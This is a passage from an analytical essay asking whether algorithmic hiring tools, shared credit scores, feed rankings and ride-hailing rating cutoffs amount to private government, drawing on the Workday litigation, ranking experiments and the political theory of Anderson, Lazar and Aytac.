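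In *Mobley v. Workday*, which is still pending, Derek Mobley argues that Workday's hiring software discriminates by race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and every employer turned him down. Because Workday is not the employer, he has to show that it acted as the employers' agent.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found that theory plausible but rejected the alternative that Workday was an employment agency, according to *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, by the law firm Akin. *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, quotes her reasoning. On Mobley's account, Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates over others, rather than merely applying the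 employers' criteria "in a rote way". An employer that tells its software to reject everyone without a nursing licence has made the rule itself, but if the software determines which nurses are promising, the vendor has made at least part of the rule.

Judge Lin went further in June 2026 on claims under California law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she held that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable. These rulings concern whether the applicants have a case to argue. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data from the applicants because its lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies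 Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

The current dispute is over whether the applicants can sue together. The court provisionally allowed a joint age-discrimination claim in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argued that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, each choosing which features to switch on and how to configure them. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

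This procedural dispute is partly about whether one company made a rule for millions of applicants or thousands of employers each made their own. Workday's point about configuration is serious because, if employers' settings differ enough, an applicant who fails with one employer may do well with the next. The applicants need evidence that something common to all the settings caused the same people to be rejected repeatedly.

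Under Colorado's new act, a court hearing a discrimination case divides fault between the developer of the software and the business that used it. The act also voids contract terms that would make one of them cover the other's share. Dividing fault seems better than requiring the court to pick a single decision-maker, since a score and a cutoff can each be harmless until someone combines them.

### Ten lenders and one score

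Suppose ten lenders each refuse 30 percent of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the refusals are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given person is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same score and cutoff, they all refuse the same 30 percent, or 300,000 in a million, even though no lender has become stricter and the average applicant still receives three refusals.

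A shared score with different cutoffs does less damage. The people whom nobody will accept are then those below the lowest cutoff, so if the most lenient lender refuses only 10 percent, 100,000 in a million have nowhere to go. Advice becomes a general rule when its users share the cutoff as well as the score. (A government that writes a private score into a public programme can have the same effect with a single user.)

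Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary choice by one employer, such as preferring applicants whose names come early in the alphabet, need not wrong anyone. A rejected applicant can try other employers, which will have other quirks. But if many employers adopt the same quirk, it keeps her out of a large part of the job market for no good reason. For Creel and Hellman, the wrong lies mainly in the scale of the exclusion, and one remedy is to restore variety, for instance by adding some randomness to the decisions.

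However, six in a million understates how often separate lenders would all refuse the same person, because even ten lenders that share no information will all refuse a man who went bankrupt last week. A fairer comparison separates good risks from poor ones. In another invented example, 800,000 of a million applicants would repay and 200,000 would not. Each independent lender refuses 15 percent of the good risks and 90 percent of the poor ones, which again makes 30 percent overall. The last column adds a shared score that recognises good risks better and refuses only 5 percent of them.

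| | Ten independent assessments | One shared score, equally accurate | One shared score, more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals, all ten lenders together | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 400,000 |
| Good risks whom every lender refuses | Fewer than 1 | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Poor risks whom at least one lender accepts | 130,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Real markets lie between independence and complete agreement. *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for classifying text, images and speech, and found some people whose inputs every system misclassified. When individual systems improved, the number of these people rarely fell. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when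 two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. An employer who changes vendors may therefore get a system that makes many of the same mistakes. Both studies measured errors on test data, though, and neither followed real applicants from one refusal to the next.

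Defenders of shared scores can point to the last column of the table. Compared with ten mediocre assessments, one good score cuts wrongful refusals by two-thirds and keeps 110,000 people out of debts they could not repay. Insisting on variety for its own sake would cause more mistakes. This objection is strong, and anyone who cares only about the total number of errors should accept it.

But the remaining errors are worse. With ten independent lenders, a good applicant is wrongly refused once or twice on average and then gets a loan, whereas the shared score leaves 40,000 good applicants with no loan at all. Which outcome is better depends on what they were applying for, because going without a store card is a nuisance, but a family refused by every landlord has nowhere to live.

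Lenders could also keep most of the benefit. If nine used the accurate score and the tenth made its own assessment, with mistakes unrelated to the score's, the number of good applicants refused by every lender would fall from 40,000 to 6,000. But the tenth lender would also accept some of the poor risks whom the others turned away, about 18,000 in this example.

The tenth lender may have no reason to use its own judgment instead of the shared score. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, shows how this can happen among employers. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, one after the other, and each can use either a shared algorithm or its own independent judgment. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's next choice. If the second firm used its own judgment, it would bring new information and might find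 someone the algorithm had underrated. When the algorithm is only somewhat more accurate than the firms' own judgment, each firm can do better by using it whatever the other does, but together they hire weaker candidates than if neither had used it.

The result does not apply directly to loans, because one bank's approval doesn't remove a borrower from the pool as a hire removes a candidate. It also weakens as the algorithm's advantage in accuracy grows. But it shows that competition will not necessarily produce the variety that applicants need. A lender may not notice the problem either, because it sees its own refusal and not the other nine. The scoring company receives a request each time someone applies, so it is much better placed to find out how often its advice leaves a person with nowhere else to borrow.

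## What a change in ranking does to people

A feed has much less power over its readers than a lender has over Ms Ortiz, who doesn't get her loan if the lender refuses. Readers don't have to act on what a feed shows them, and they can scroll past the top post. Any claim that a ranking formula binds people therefore depends on what happens when a company changes it. A change can alter what readers see, what they believe or feel, and what suppliers such as publishers, creators, sellers and political parties produce to be seen. Researchers have measured the effects on readers in large experiments. There is much less evidence about suppliers, although they often have more to lose.

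### What readers see

Some changes to a formula do almost nothing, like the swap of X's weights that left the order of posts nearly intact. Others change a feed a great deal. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each of them: the ten that Twitter's ranking put first, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all the posts in random order. Those that Twitter's ranking had picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much the ratings ordinarily vary. By convention, researchers call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.)

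Milli and colleagues found only partial support for the defence a company might offer, that its formula only gives people what they want. When asked whether they wanted to see posts like these, participants liked Twitter's selection very slightly better overall, but they liked its political posts less than the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Re-sorting the same posts by the participants' stated wishes reduced both anger and partisanship, but it had a drawback. Partisanship fell mainly because fewer posts came from the other political side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

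The ranking also affects which kinds of supplier get space. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that X users would see in the ranked feed and in the chronological one. Posts from news organisations made up about 27 percent of the chronological feed but only 11 percent of the ranked one, while the share from political activists was about 22 percent in the chronological feed and 27 percent in the ranked one. These figures come from 2023, and X has changed its formula many times since.

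A company can also change what people see without meaning to. In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform tried to get people off their phones at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to sleep, and between 1 and 5 a.m. the platform added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores for a random tenth of users. It removed the bonus for each user once it had shown them a clip. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, followed 200,000 users, half of whom were eligible for the bonus. During the campaign week, the eligible users spent 14.75 percent more time on the app in those early hours than the others, and they were still spending 3.6 percent more eight weeks later.

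Luo and colleagues think the recommender used people's reactions to the clips to learn that it had been showing them too little celebrity entertainment, and then adjusted their feeds. They infer this from the pattern of recommendations, but the clips alone can hardly explain an effect that outlasted the bonus by two months. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to videos about games was also about 4 percent larger for users who had been eligible for the bonus than for the others, while the share for books was 2.4 percent smaller and for current affairs 1.3 percent smaller. People who make videos about books lost a little ground because of a bonus for something else, though nobody had decided that they should.

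### What readers believe and feel

Meta and outside academics ran the best-known experiments on attitudes on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers a feed that showed the newest posts first. The volunteers spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Their exposure to uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) kept Facebook's ranking but pushed down everything from friends, Pages and groups that shared the volunteer's politics. Such posts fell from 54 to 36 percent of what the volunteers saw.

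Researchers ran three later experiments without the platforms' help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered X's feed as it loaded. A language model identified political posts that expressed attitudes such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used the same technique to test five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X together. Four were meant to ease political hostility, for example by favouring posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable. The fifth inserted posts from credible news outlets to try to increase people's knowledge of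 the news. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to use either X's own ranking or its chronological feed.

Several of these experiments used a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a party's supporters from 0 to 100 degrees.

| Experiment | Participants | Length of the change | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | More than 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | None detected |
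| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected on eight measures |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 degrees colder with more |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap in warmth between the parties about 1.5 degrees narrower |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Turning the ranking on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off had no effect |

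Much of this table supports a sceptical view of ranking's effects. The two largest experiments found none. Another study in the same project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements from tens of thousands of people's feeds for six weeks and detected no effect on their knowledge, polarisation or turnout. The effects that researchers did find were small, and two of the three experiments that found them used rankings the researchers had built mostly to change feelings. Stray and colleagues found significant changes in only three of their ten main outcomes, and one of those was that people reported a slightly worse experience. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or attitudes to partisan violence. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry while scrolling, but the survey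 afterwards found no difference in anger.

The simplest explanation is that persuasion is difficult and feeds contain little politics. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that political content made up 6.9 percent of what the median American user saw on Facebook. The volunteers in 2020 saw different posts for three months, while television, family and a lifetime of party loyalty also influenced their views.

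Critics of the 2020 studies object that Meta was changing its ranking while they ran. After the vote in November, Facebook introduced emergency measures to reduce misinformation. In a 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that volunteers who kept the ranked feed had therefore seen less misinformation than usual. This criticism most weakens the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content, since the ranked feed would normally have contained more of it than it did during the study. It does less to explain why attitudes did not change, because the two groups still saw very different feeds. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the project, thought that Meta's control of the agenda had limited the researchers' independence, but he still called the studies "rigorous", as Iyer reports.

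The experiment on X suggests a more serious limit. Most of the volunteers in 2020 had used ranked feeds for years, so the researchers measured what happens when ranking stops. Gauthier and colleagues could also measure what happens when it starts, because about a quarter of their participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed became, for example, 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. They also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them if they later switched back. If Facebook's ranking had affected people in the same way, turning it off for three months would have revealed little, but nobody knows whether it had. The X users who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may react to ranking differently from other people. Even among them, ranking changed neither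 party loyalty nor dislike of the other party.

The null results and the small positive ones can also be reconciled. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 on their overall index of hostility between the parties, which the earlier experiment would probably have missed. If hostility follows a bell curve, a shift of that size would move about one person in a hundred across the midpoint, or about 2.5 million of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in late 2020. This figure is only an illustration, since the participants in the Stray study were desktop users who had agreed to install an extension. But it shows how an effect too small for any user to notice could still interest a political party.

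An effect like that is influence, perhaps on a scale that ought to worry people, but it is not binding force. No reader in these experiments faced an outcome that the formula had settled and that she could not practically avoid. The sceptic is mostly right about the effect on readers' opinions.

But these experiments could not have detected a change in what people post. Each changed the feeds of only a few thousand volunteers. A newspaper with millions of followers has no reason to rewrite its headlines for 23,377 of them, so both groups in such an experiment still choose from posts that people wrote for the existing formula. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everybody, partly because creators would adapt. Testing that prediction would require a change to the whole platform.

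### What suppliers do to be seen

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family, over posts and videos that people consumed passively. The *Wall Street Journal* published details in September 2021, from internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. Under an internal points system for the new objective, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. The scale did not refer to anger, but people comment at length when they disagree, and a long, furious reply earned as many points as thirty likes.

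According to the documents, Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that a Polish political party's social media team had told them it was posting more negative content because of the change in the algorithm. The team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, also complained to Facebook, writing that divisive posts were doing best under the new system and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind.

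This evidence is better at showing why the party turned to attacks than how much it did so. The party's figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and the *Journal* did not publish a count of the posts. Poland held two national votes in 2019, which could have made campaigning nastier whatever the ranking formula, and a party that has turned to attacks has an interest in blaming somebody else. Haugen described the problem to a US Senate committee in October 2021, but she joined Facebook only in 2019, so her testimony on this point relied on the documents and does not independently confirm them.

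However, the party was admitting something unflattering, in private, to the company that could do something about it, and Facebook's researchers had no evident reason to exaggerate their employer's role. The documents are therefore good evidence that some suppliers believed the formula rewarded attacks and changed what they made because of it. They don't show how many suppliers did so, or whether voters got a worse campaign as a result. To find out, researchers would need dated posts from many parties before and after the change, preferably alongside the same parties' posts on a platform that had kept its formula.

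Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) made a roughly similar comparison in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, but studied the reach of posts rather than their tone. They compared more than 5 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organisations with posts by 21 pages unrelated to news, such as Walmart's and the National Football League's. Meta began pushing political and news content down the feed in 2021. Between then and 2024, reactions to news posts fell by 78 percent, a much larger drop than any that followed the 2018 change, while reactions to the other pages rose. When Meta reversed its policy in January 2025, reactions to news began to recover.

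The news organisations did not respond by posting less, and visits to the websites of those for which Talaga and colleagues had figures stayed fairly stable. This counts against the view that a demotion on Facebook ruins a publisher. Reactions are only a proxy for views, and views on Facebook are not income. The outlets may have worked harder to find readers elsewhere, and visitor numbers do not measure that extra effort, but large national brands evidently could find them.

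Smaller businesses that depend on referrals can lose most of their traffic when a search engine demotes them. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results while demoting rival price-comparison sites. The Commission found that after the demotions, traffic to some rivals suddenly fell by 85 percent in the United Kingdom, up to 92 percent in Germany and 80 percent in France, and that other factors could not explain the drops. These sites were among the worst hit, so their losses were not typical. Google maintained that it had been improving its results for shoppers. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

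### Whom a ranking binds

The same ranking change can be trivial for readers and severe for a supplier, because it can affect a small share of what readers see but a large share of the supplier's audience. News was 6.7 percent of what the median American user saw on Facebook in 2020. Removing 78 percent of that news would replace about one post in twenty, and many readers would not notice. A news organisation would lose nearly four-fifths of its audience on Facebook. An experiment could correctly find that such a change had no effect on readers' opinions without measuring how it affected the news organisation.

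The formula fully determines a supplier's place in the feed, but how much it binds the supplier depends on whether the supplier can reach the same people another way. A national newspaper with loyal readers often can, while a price-comparison site that gets most of its visitors from one search engine cannot. For that site, a demotion comes close to being refused a loan when every other lender uses the same score. A publisher whose novel drops out of a small bookshop's suggestions loses a few sales but can still sell the book through every other shop.

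Competition makes the pressure harder to resist. Suppose two parties compete for space in voters' feeds and the formula rewards attacks. If one party starts attacking, the other loses reach until it does the same. Once both attack, neither is better off than before, but whichever stops first will lose reach again. The formula can therefore govern what both parties publish even if both dislike it. It does not force them, because either could accept a smaller audience, and a party that chooses to attack its opponents is responsible for the attacks.

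Readers have less freedom than scrolling suggests, because they can choose only among the posts that suppliers decided to make. If a reader switches to a chronological feed, the formula no longer orders the posts but still affects what people write. A Polish voter who has never had a Facebook account has nothing to switch off, and if the party's account of its own conduct is right, that voter got a nastier campaign too. Neither the reader nor the voter is bound in the way that a demoted website is. If the weights of a feed bind anyone, they bind suppliers who have no comparable route to an audience, and a case for public control based on the manipulation of readers' opinions relies on the weaker evidence.

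## What private government means

A company can make decisions that matter to people without governing them. If the only bakery in a village closes, the villagers go without fresh bread, but the baker has not governed them. Saying that companies govern the people they rank and score is therefore a stronger claim than saying that they affect them. The best-known source of the stronger claim is a theory about the workplace by Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan.

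The second lecture in *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (Anderson, 2015) describes an ordinary American company as a government. It gives almost everyone a superior to obey, and orders can change at any time, without notice or appeal. The government owns all the equipment, plans all the production and may search people's belongings. It cannot imprison or execute anyone, so its usual punishment is exile, which means losing your job.

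Anderson defines government as existing wherever some people have the authority to give others orders, backed by sanctions, in some part of life. States, parents and employers all govern in this sense. A government is private if it treats its orders, and its reasons for punishing people, as none of the business of those it governs. "Private" therefore describes a government's relation to the people it governs, not whether the state owns it, just as a club's accounts can be private from outsiders but public to members. A dictatorship is a private government even though it is a state, and a company would be a public government if its workers had a real say in its decisions. Most cases fall somewhere between, because laws and customs limit what rulers of either kind can do.

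Anderson objects to private government because of its effect on freedom, and she distinguishes three kinds. People have negative freedom if nobody interferes with them, positive freedom if they have plenty of worthwhile options, and republican freedom if nobody dominates them, meaning that they are not subject to anyone's arbitrary, unaccountable will. A castaway alone on an island has perfect negative and republican freedom but little positive freedom, because there is little he can do there. A king's favourite may be rich and left in peace, but he lacks republican freedom because the king can imprison him at any time. Private government takes away republican freedom even when the ruler is kind. A law that stops employers from firing people for being gay interferes with employers, but Anderson argues that it gives their workers more freedom of all three kinds.

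### The driver and four worse fits

The ride-hailing driver fits Anderson's account best of the five test cases. The company in effect orders drivers to keep their average rating above a cutoff, and it enforces the order by removing those who fall below it. *Beyond Riding* (2025), drawing on earlier research, describes strict five-star thresholds as a way for companies to discipline drivers through their reputations.

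An order to keep an average rating above a cutoff can be harder to follow than it sounds. Suppose the cutoff is 4.6 out of five. A driver who gets four stars from every passenger averages 4.0 and loses the work, though the passengers may have meant four stars as a compliment. A driver who otherwise gets only fives falls below the cutoff once more than one passenger in ten gives a single star. Both drivers have to please each passenger, whatever that passenger wants, without specific instructions from the company such as to brake more gently or talk less. This gives every passenger a small share of the company's power over drivers.

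Drivers also have reason to say that the company treats its decisions as none of their business. *FareShare* (2025) reports that Uber and Lyft drivers can learn suddenly, by pop-up, text message or email, that they have been removed, and that neither company has clear thresholds for what counts as a violation. Drivers got little notice and no due process until an ordinance in 2021 and later laws protected some of them. Those laws made the companies' government of drivers less private, and the EU's Platform Work Directive is meant to do the same.

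The evidence is better on removals in general than on star ratings. *FareShare* lists three common causes of removal: safety complaints, problems with background checks or documents, and doubts about a driver's account. The absence of low average ratings from this list could mean that the rating cutoff matters little, or that drivers fear it enough that few fall below it. A count of removals could not distinguish between these explanations, because few drivers would be removed for low ratings in either case.

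A ride-hailing company can object that it gives no orders, since drivers choose their own hours and the cutoff is just a condition of doing business. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made a similar argument about all firms in 1972. They wrote that an employer who tells a worker to type a letter has no more authority than a shopper who tells a grocer which brand of tuna to sell. In their view, either side can only stop dealing with the other or sue over a broken agreement.

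Anderson replies that this is like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. Besides firing or suing workers, bosses can give them worse hours or dirtier jobs. Quitting often hurts the worker more than the boss, so the threat to quit is weak. The driver falls between the worker and the grocer. He decides when to work, as a grocer decides when to open. But while a grocer who displeases a shopper loses one customer, a driver whose score falls below the cutoff loses every passenger on the app.

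The other four cases don't fit the idea of private government well. The lender that refuses Ms Ortiz a loan because she scored 610 gives her no orders, so it isn't punishing her for disobedience. A credit score does work a little like an instruction, since some borrowers pay their bills early to raise theirs, but a rental applicant who has never heard of the screening company can't be following its orders. Ms Ortiz and the rental applicant have a stronger complaint about secrecy. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, plainly treated its scoring weights as none of OQ's business.

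Readers of a feed don't receive orders either. People who post on it do receive some, such as a ban on nudity, and may lose their accounts for disobeying. But X's formula ranks replies lower without forbidding anyone to write them. The bookshop's customers have no say in how it recommends novels, and few people think they should. Keeping people out of a decision is often harmless when the decision doesn't require them to do anything.

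### Governing without orders

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that government does not need orders. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) defines governing as settling, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms that make up a community or institution. Lazar criticises Anderson for concentrating on commands backed by threats of force. The word "force" is unfair to her, since the companies she describes can only demote people, fire them or make their work unpleasant. But he is right that her definition requires an order, which somebody could in principle disobey. One could conclude from that definition that the feed and the scores do not govern anyone.

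Lazar distinguishes two ways of exercising power. Extrinsic power shapes people's interactions from outside, as a law does. People still interact directly, and they can break the law if they are willing to risk the penalty. Intermediary power belongs to a go-between through which people interact, and which can therefore determine what is possible in those interactions. For example, users of one of Meta's virtual worlds had complained of groping. Meta could have banned it and punished offenders, which would have left users able to disobey. Instead, it put a boundary around each avatar that other avatars could not cross.

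A ranking formula is a form of intermediary power in this sense. It determines whose posts reach whom, and the software applies that decision without any action by the author or the reader. If X's filters drop a post that Grok has labelled as violent, readers of the "For You" page do not get to decide whether to look at it.

Lazar tests the idea on an imaginary place called Pre-Emptopolis. Its inhabitants spend most of their time in a virtual world run by a single set of algorithmic systems. The designers chose the norms, and the software makes it impossible to break them. A punch never lands, a theft fails, and a message that violates the designers' standards never reaches anyone. Pre-Emptopolis therefore needs no commands, police or punishments. Its inhabitants cannot have a duty to obey, because such a duty makes sense only for people who could disobey.

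Nobody in Pre-Emptopolis makes laws or forces anyone to comply, but its inhabitants could surely ask what gave the designers the right to decide which actions would be possible. Many political philosophers have treated authority as the right to make laws and force people to comply, which would rule out that question. Lazar concludes that the basic question concerns the right to govern, and that coercion is only one way of governing. He adds that the question may be more urgent without coercion, because a state has to publish its laws if it wants people to follow them, while Pre-Emptopolis would run just as well if nobody knew the rules.

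The Pre-Emptopolis example is persuasive partly because its inhabitants have nowhere else to go. A chess program also makes illegal moves impossible, but nobody questions its authority to do so, because a player who dislikes the rules can close the program. If people could move among a thousand virtual worlds with their friends and belongings, whoever designed one of them would seem more like a game designer than a ruler. Pre-Emptopolis does show that power can need justification even where nobody gives orders. But removing people's options is not enough to make someone their ruler, and how hard it is to leave also seems to matter a great deal.

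Lazar's revision also fits the feed better than the scores. His intermediaries carry communication or dealings between people, and he explicitly excludes software that only analyses data to help someone decide, such as a risk score that a judge consults before granting bail. A credit score that a loan officer consults looks much the same. However, the broader definition of governing can include scores. If every lender refuses everyone below 620, the lenders and the scoring company have together set and enforced a norm about who may borrow, though perhaps none of them intended to.

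### Do platforms dominate people?

The political theorist Uğur Aytac reaches a similar conclusion by staying closer to Anderson's idea of republican freedom. *Digital Domination* (Aytac, 2022) borrows its definition of domination from the philosopher Philip Pettit. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, and interference is arbitrary if the party subject to it has no control over it. Domination does not require the stronger party to use its power, or to use it badly.

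Aytac argues that social media companies dominate people as citizens, because they control speech that citizens need in order to challenge their governments. In 2020 Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after the group posted in support of Black Lives Matter. Whether or not Twitter had a good reason, the group's access to a large public depended on Twitter's decision. Aytac argues that companies can dominate people even if they let them reach far more listeners than before, just as a lender may dominate a borrower even though the loan widens the borrower's options.

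Aytac's second argument is about ranking. Citizens can argue with opponents patiently or attack them, and each approach has its place. Aytac argues that a feed that rewards outrage makes patience harder, so the company interferes with citizens' choice even if it deletes nothing. This argument is weaker than the one about suspensions. Aytac calls the evidence on echo chambers mixed, and the later experiments on readers found either no change in hostility between parties or a small one. A company can dominate people without interfering with them, but it must have the capacity to interfere. The Polish party's account of its campaign suggests that a ranking formula may push those who supply content towards attacks more strongly than it pushes readers.

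The argument about ranking also applies very broadly. Aytac says that a feed would still dominate people if it made patient debate easier but finding allies harder. But any order of posts, including newest first, makes some kinds of conversation harder than others. So he is objecting to the company's unchecked control, and his objection would apply to a good formula as much as to a bad one.

Lazar also worries about unchecked control, but he avoids the language of domination and measures liberty by the risk of wrongful interference. He does so for two reasons. First, nobody could eliminate the mere possibility of interference, or should want to. Second, "domination" combines three complaints that explain more when kept apart: the company may treat you wrongly, it stands above you, and you and others have no share in shaping the rules you live under.

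If two ride-hailing companies can each remove any driver they like, but one wrongly removes 1 in 1,000 drivers each year and the other 50 in 1,000, a theory that looks only at what the companies could do treats their drivers alike. On Lazar's view, drivers at the second company have much less liberty, though those at the first can still complain that they have no say. His approach seems more useful for deciding which company to worry about first, and it doesn't excuse the better one. But it needs figures that companies may not disclose. An outsider can learn from a contract that a company may remove drivers without giving a reason, but not how often it removes them wrongly.

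### Does competition protect people?

In *Tanner lecture comment*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2015) argues that Anderson exaggerates the power of companies. He doesn't worry much about dictatorial bosses if workers can leave easily. He argues that Anderson's picture requires employers to face little competition for workers, and the best study he knows found that even Walmart lacked significant power over workers in most regions. He adds that even a powerful employer could gain by offering more freedom, because workers value it and will accept lower pay in return. He also argues that some firings that seem arbitrary protect other workers, such as the firing of a colleague who posts racist comments.

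Cowen accepts that many jobs are too hard to leave. In America, a worker who quits may lose health insurance or the right to stay in the country. He blames government policy for much of this and would change the policy.

The philosopher Chetan Cetty collected the evidence against Cowen in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*. The Economic Policy Institute published it as part of a project premised on unequal bargaining power between workers and employers, and Anderson wrote the preface, so Cetty is hardly neutral. But the research he cites weakens Cowen's first argument. Many economists now measure an employer's power by the time and money a worker needs to find an equally good job, which can be substantial even in a city with many employers. A 2018 review of this research found strong evidence of such power. In a survey of 11,505 people, 18 percent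 were working under a noncompete agreement, which restricts them from joining a rival. More than 30 percent of people with noncompetes learned of them only after accepting the job.

The evidence on Cowen's second argument is less clear. If employers trade freedom for wages, pleasant jobs should pay less than unpleasant ones that need the same skills. Cetty cites a review that found that studies often report the opposite. However, employers may offer highly skilled people both better pay and better conditions, in which case a study that measured skill poorly would miss any trade-off. Cowen is also right that Anderson describes abuses without showing how common they are, but she makes the stronger argument about what workers lose by leaving a job.

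Little of this evidence concerns ride-hailing, where a driver can work for two companies on the same day. Cetty reports that Uber drivers stay about three months on average, so they can evidently leave. But departures put pressure on a company only if it has trouble replacing the people who leave, and Uber has attracted enough new drivers to do so.

Removal under the same rating cutoff can also cost one driver a little extra income and another the money for rent. *Talking About Private Government* (Cetty, 2022), a peer-reviewed version of the argument, cites tax data showing that fewer than half of the people who worked through online platforms in 2016 earned more than $2,500 from that work that year. Most were adding to other income.

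Competition helps the people scored even less, because they are not the customers. A landlord who thinks he is losing good tenants because of SafeRent's scores can buy scores from another company, but Mary Louis could not choose which company would score her. Screening companies therefore compete to please landlords. That may make their scores more accurate, which would help some applicants, but it gives the companies little reason to explain a score or hear a complaint about the formula.

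Users of a feed are in a different position, because what they would lose by leaving depends on what other people do. Suppose a woman keeps up with 200 people on Facebook but prefers a rival's ranking. She would lose nobody if they all moved together, but if she moves alone she leaves all 200 behind. All of them may therefore stay even if they all prefer the rival. Aytac uses this network effect to argue that users cannot realistically leave. His argument is most convincing for people who need a large public, such as campaigners. It is weaker for someone who mainly wants to see photographs of her nephews, because her sister can send them to her directly.

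### Newspapers and supermarkets

If deciding what reaches whom is a way of governing, newspapers and supermarkets seem to govern too. An editor decides which letters readers see, and a supermarket decides which jams to put at eye level. The supermarket can also ruin a small producer by dropping her jam. Lazar accepts that go-betweens, including brokers, matchmakers and media companies, have always had power.

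In his view, the combination of scale and adaptiveness is new. Companies such as Meta can adjust what billions of people see, one person at a time, and can change the whole system when an executive decides to. Laws and languages also shape the lives of millions, but nobody can quickly change them to suit each person, while a matchmaker can adapt to each client but has only a few.

Aytac draws the line elsewhere. Newspaper owners owe their power mainly to money, so people who pool enough of it can start a rival paper, whereas a rival social network also needs everyone's friends to move. And a newspaper controls what its journalists say, while a social media company controls what ordinary citizens say to one another. (American law also protects an editor's choices as speech, which gives newspapers a separate defence.)

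These proposals leave three features that might separate governing from ordinary business.

| Case | Scale | Does it adapt to each person? | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed, for a reader | More than 2 billion users | Yes | Moderate, because contacts stay behind |
| Facebook's feed, for a publisher | The same | Yes | Low for a famous newspaper, high for a site with no other audience |
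| Credit cutoff that all lenders share | A whole market | No | Very high |
| Tenant score | Every landlord who buys it | No | High if most local landlords use it |
| Driver's rating cutoff | All of one company's drivers | No | Low for some part-timers, high for those who live on the income |
| Bookshop's recommender | A few customers | Yes | Almost none |
| Newspaper, for a reader | Its readership | No | Low |
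| Large supermarket, for a small producer | Thousands of suppliers | A little | High |

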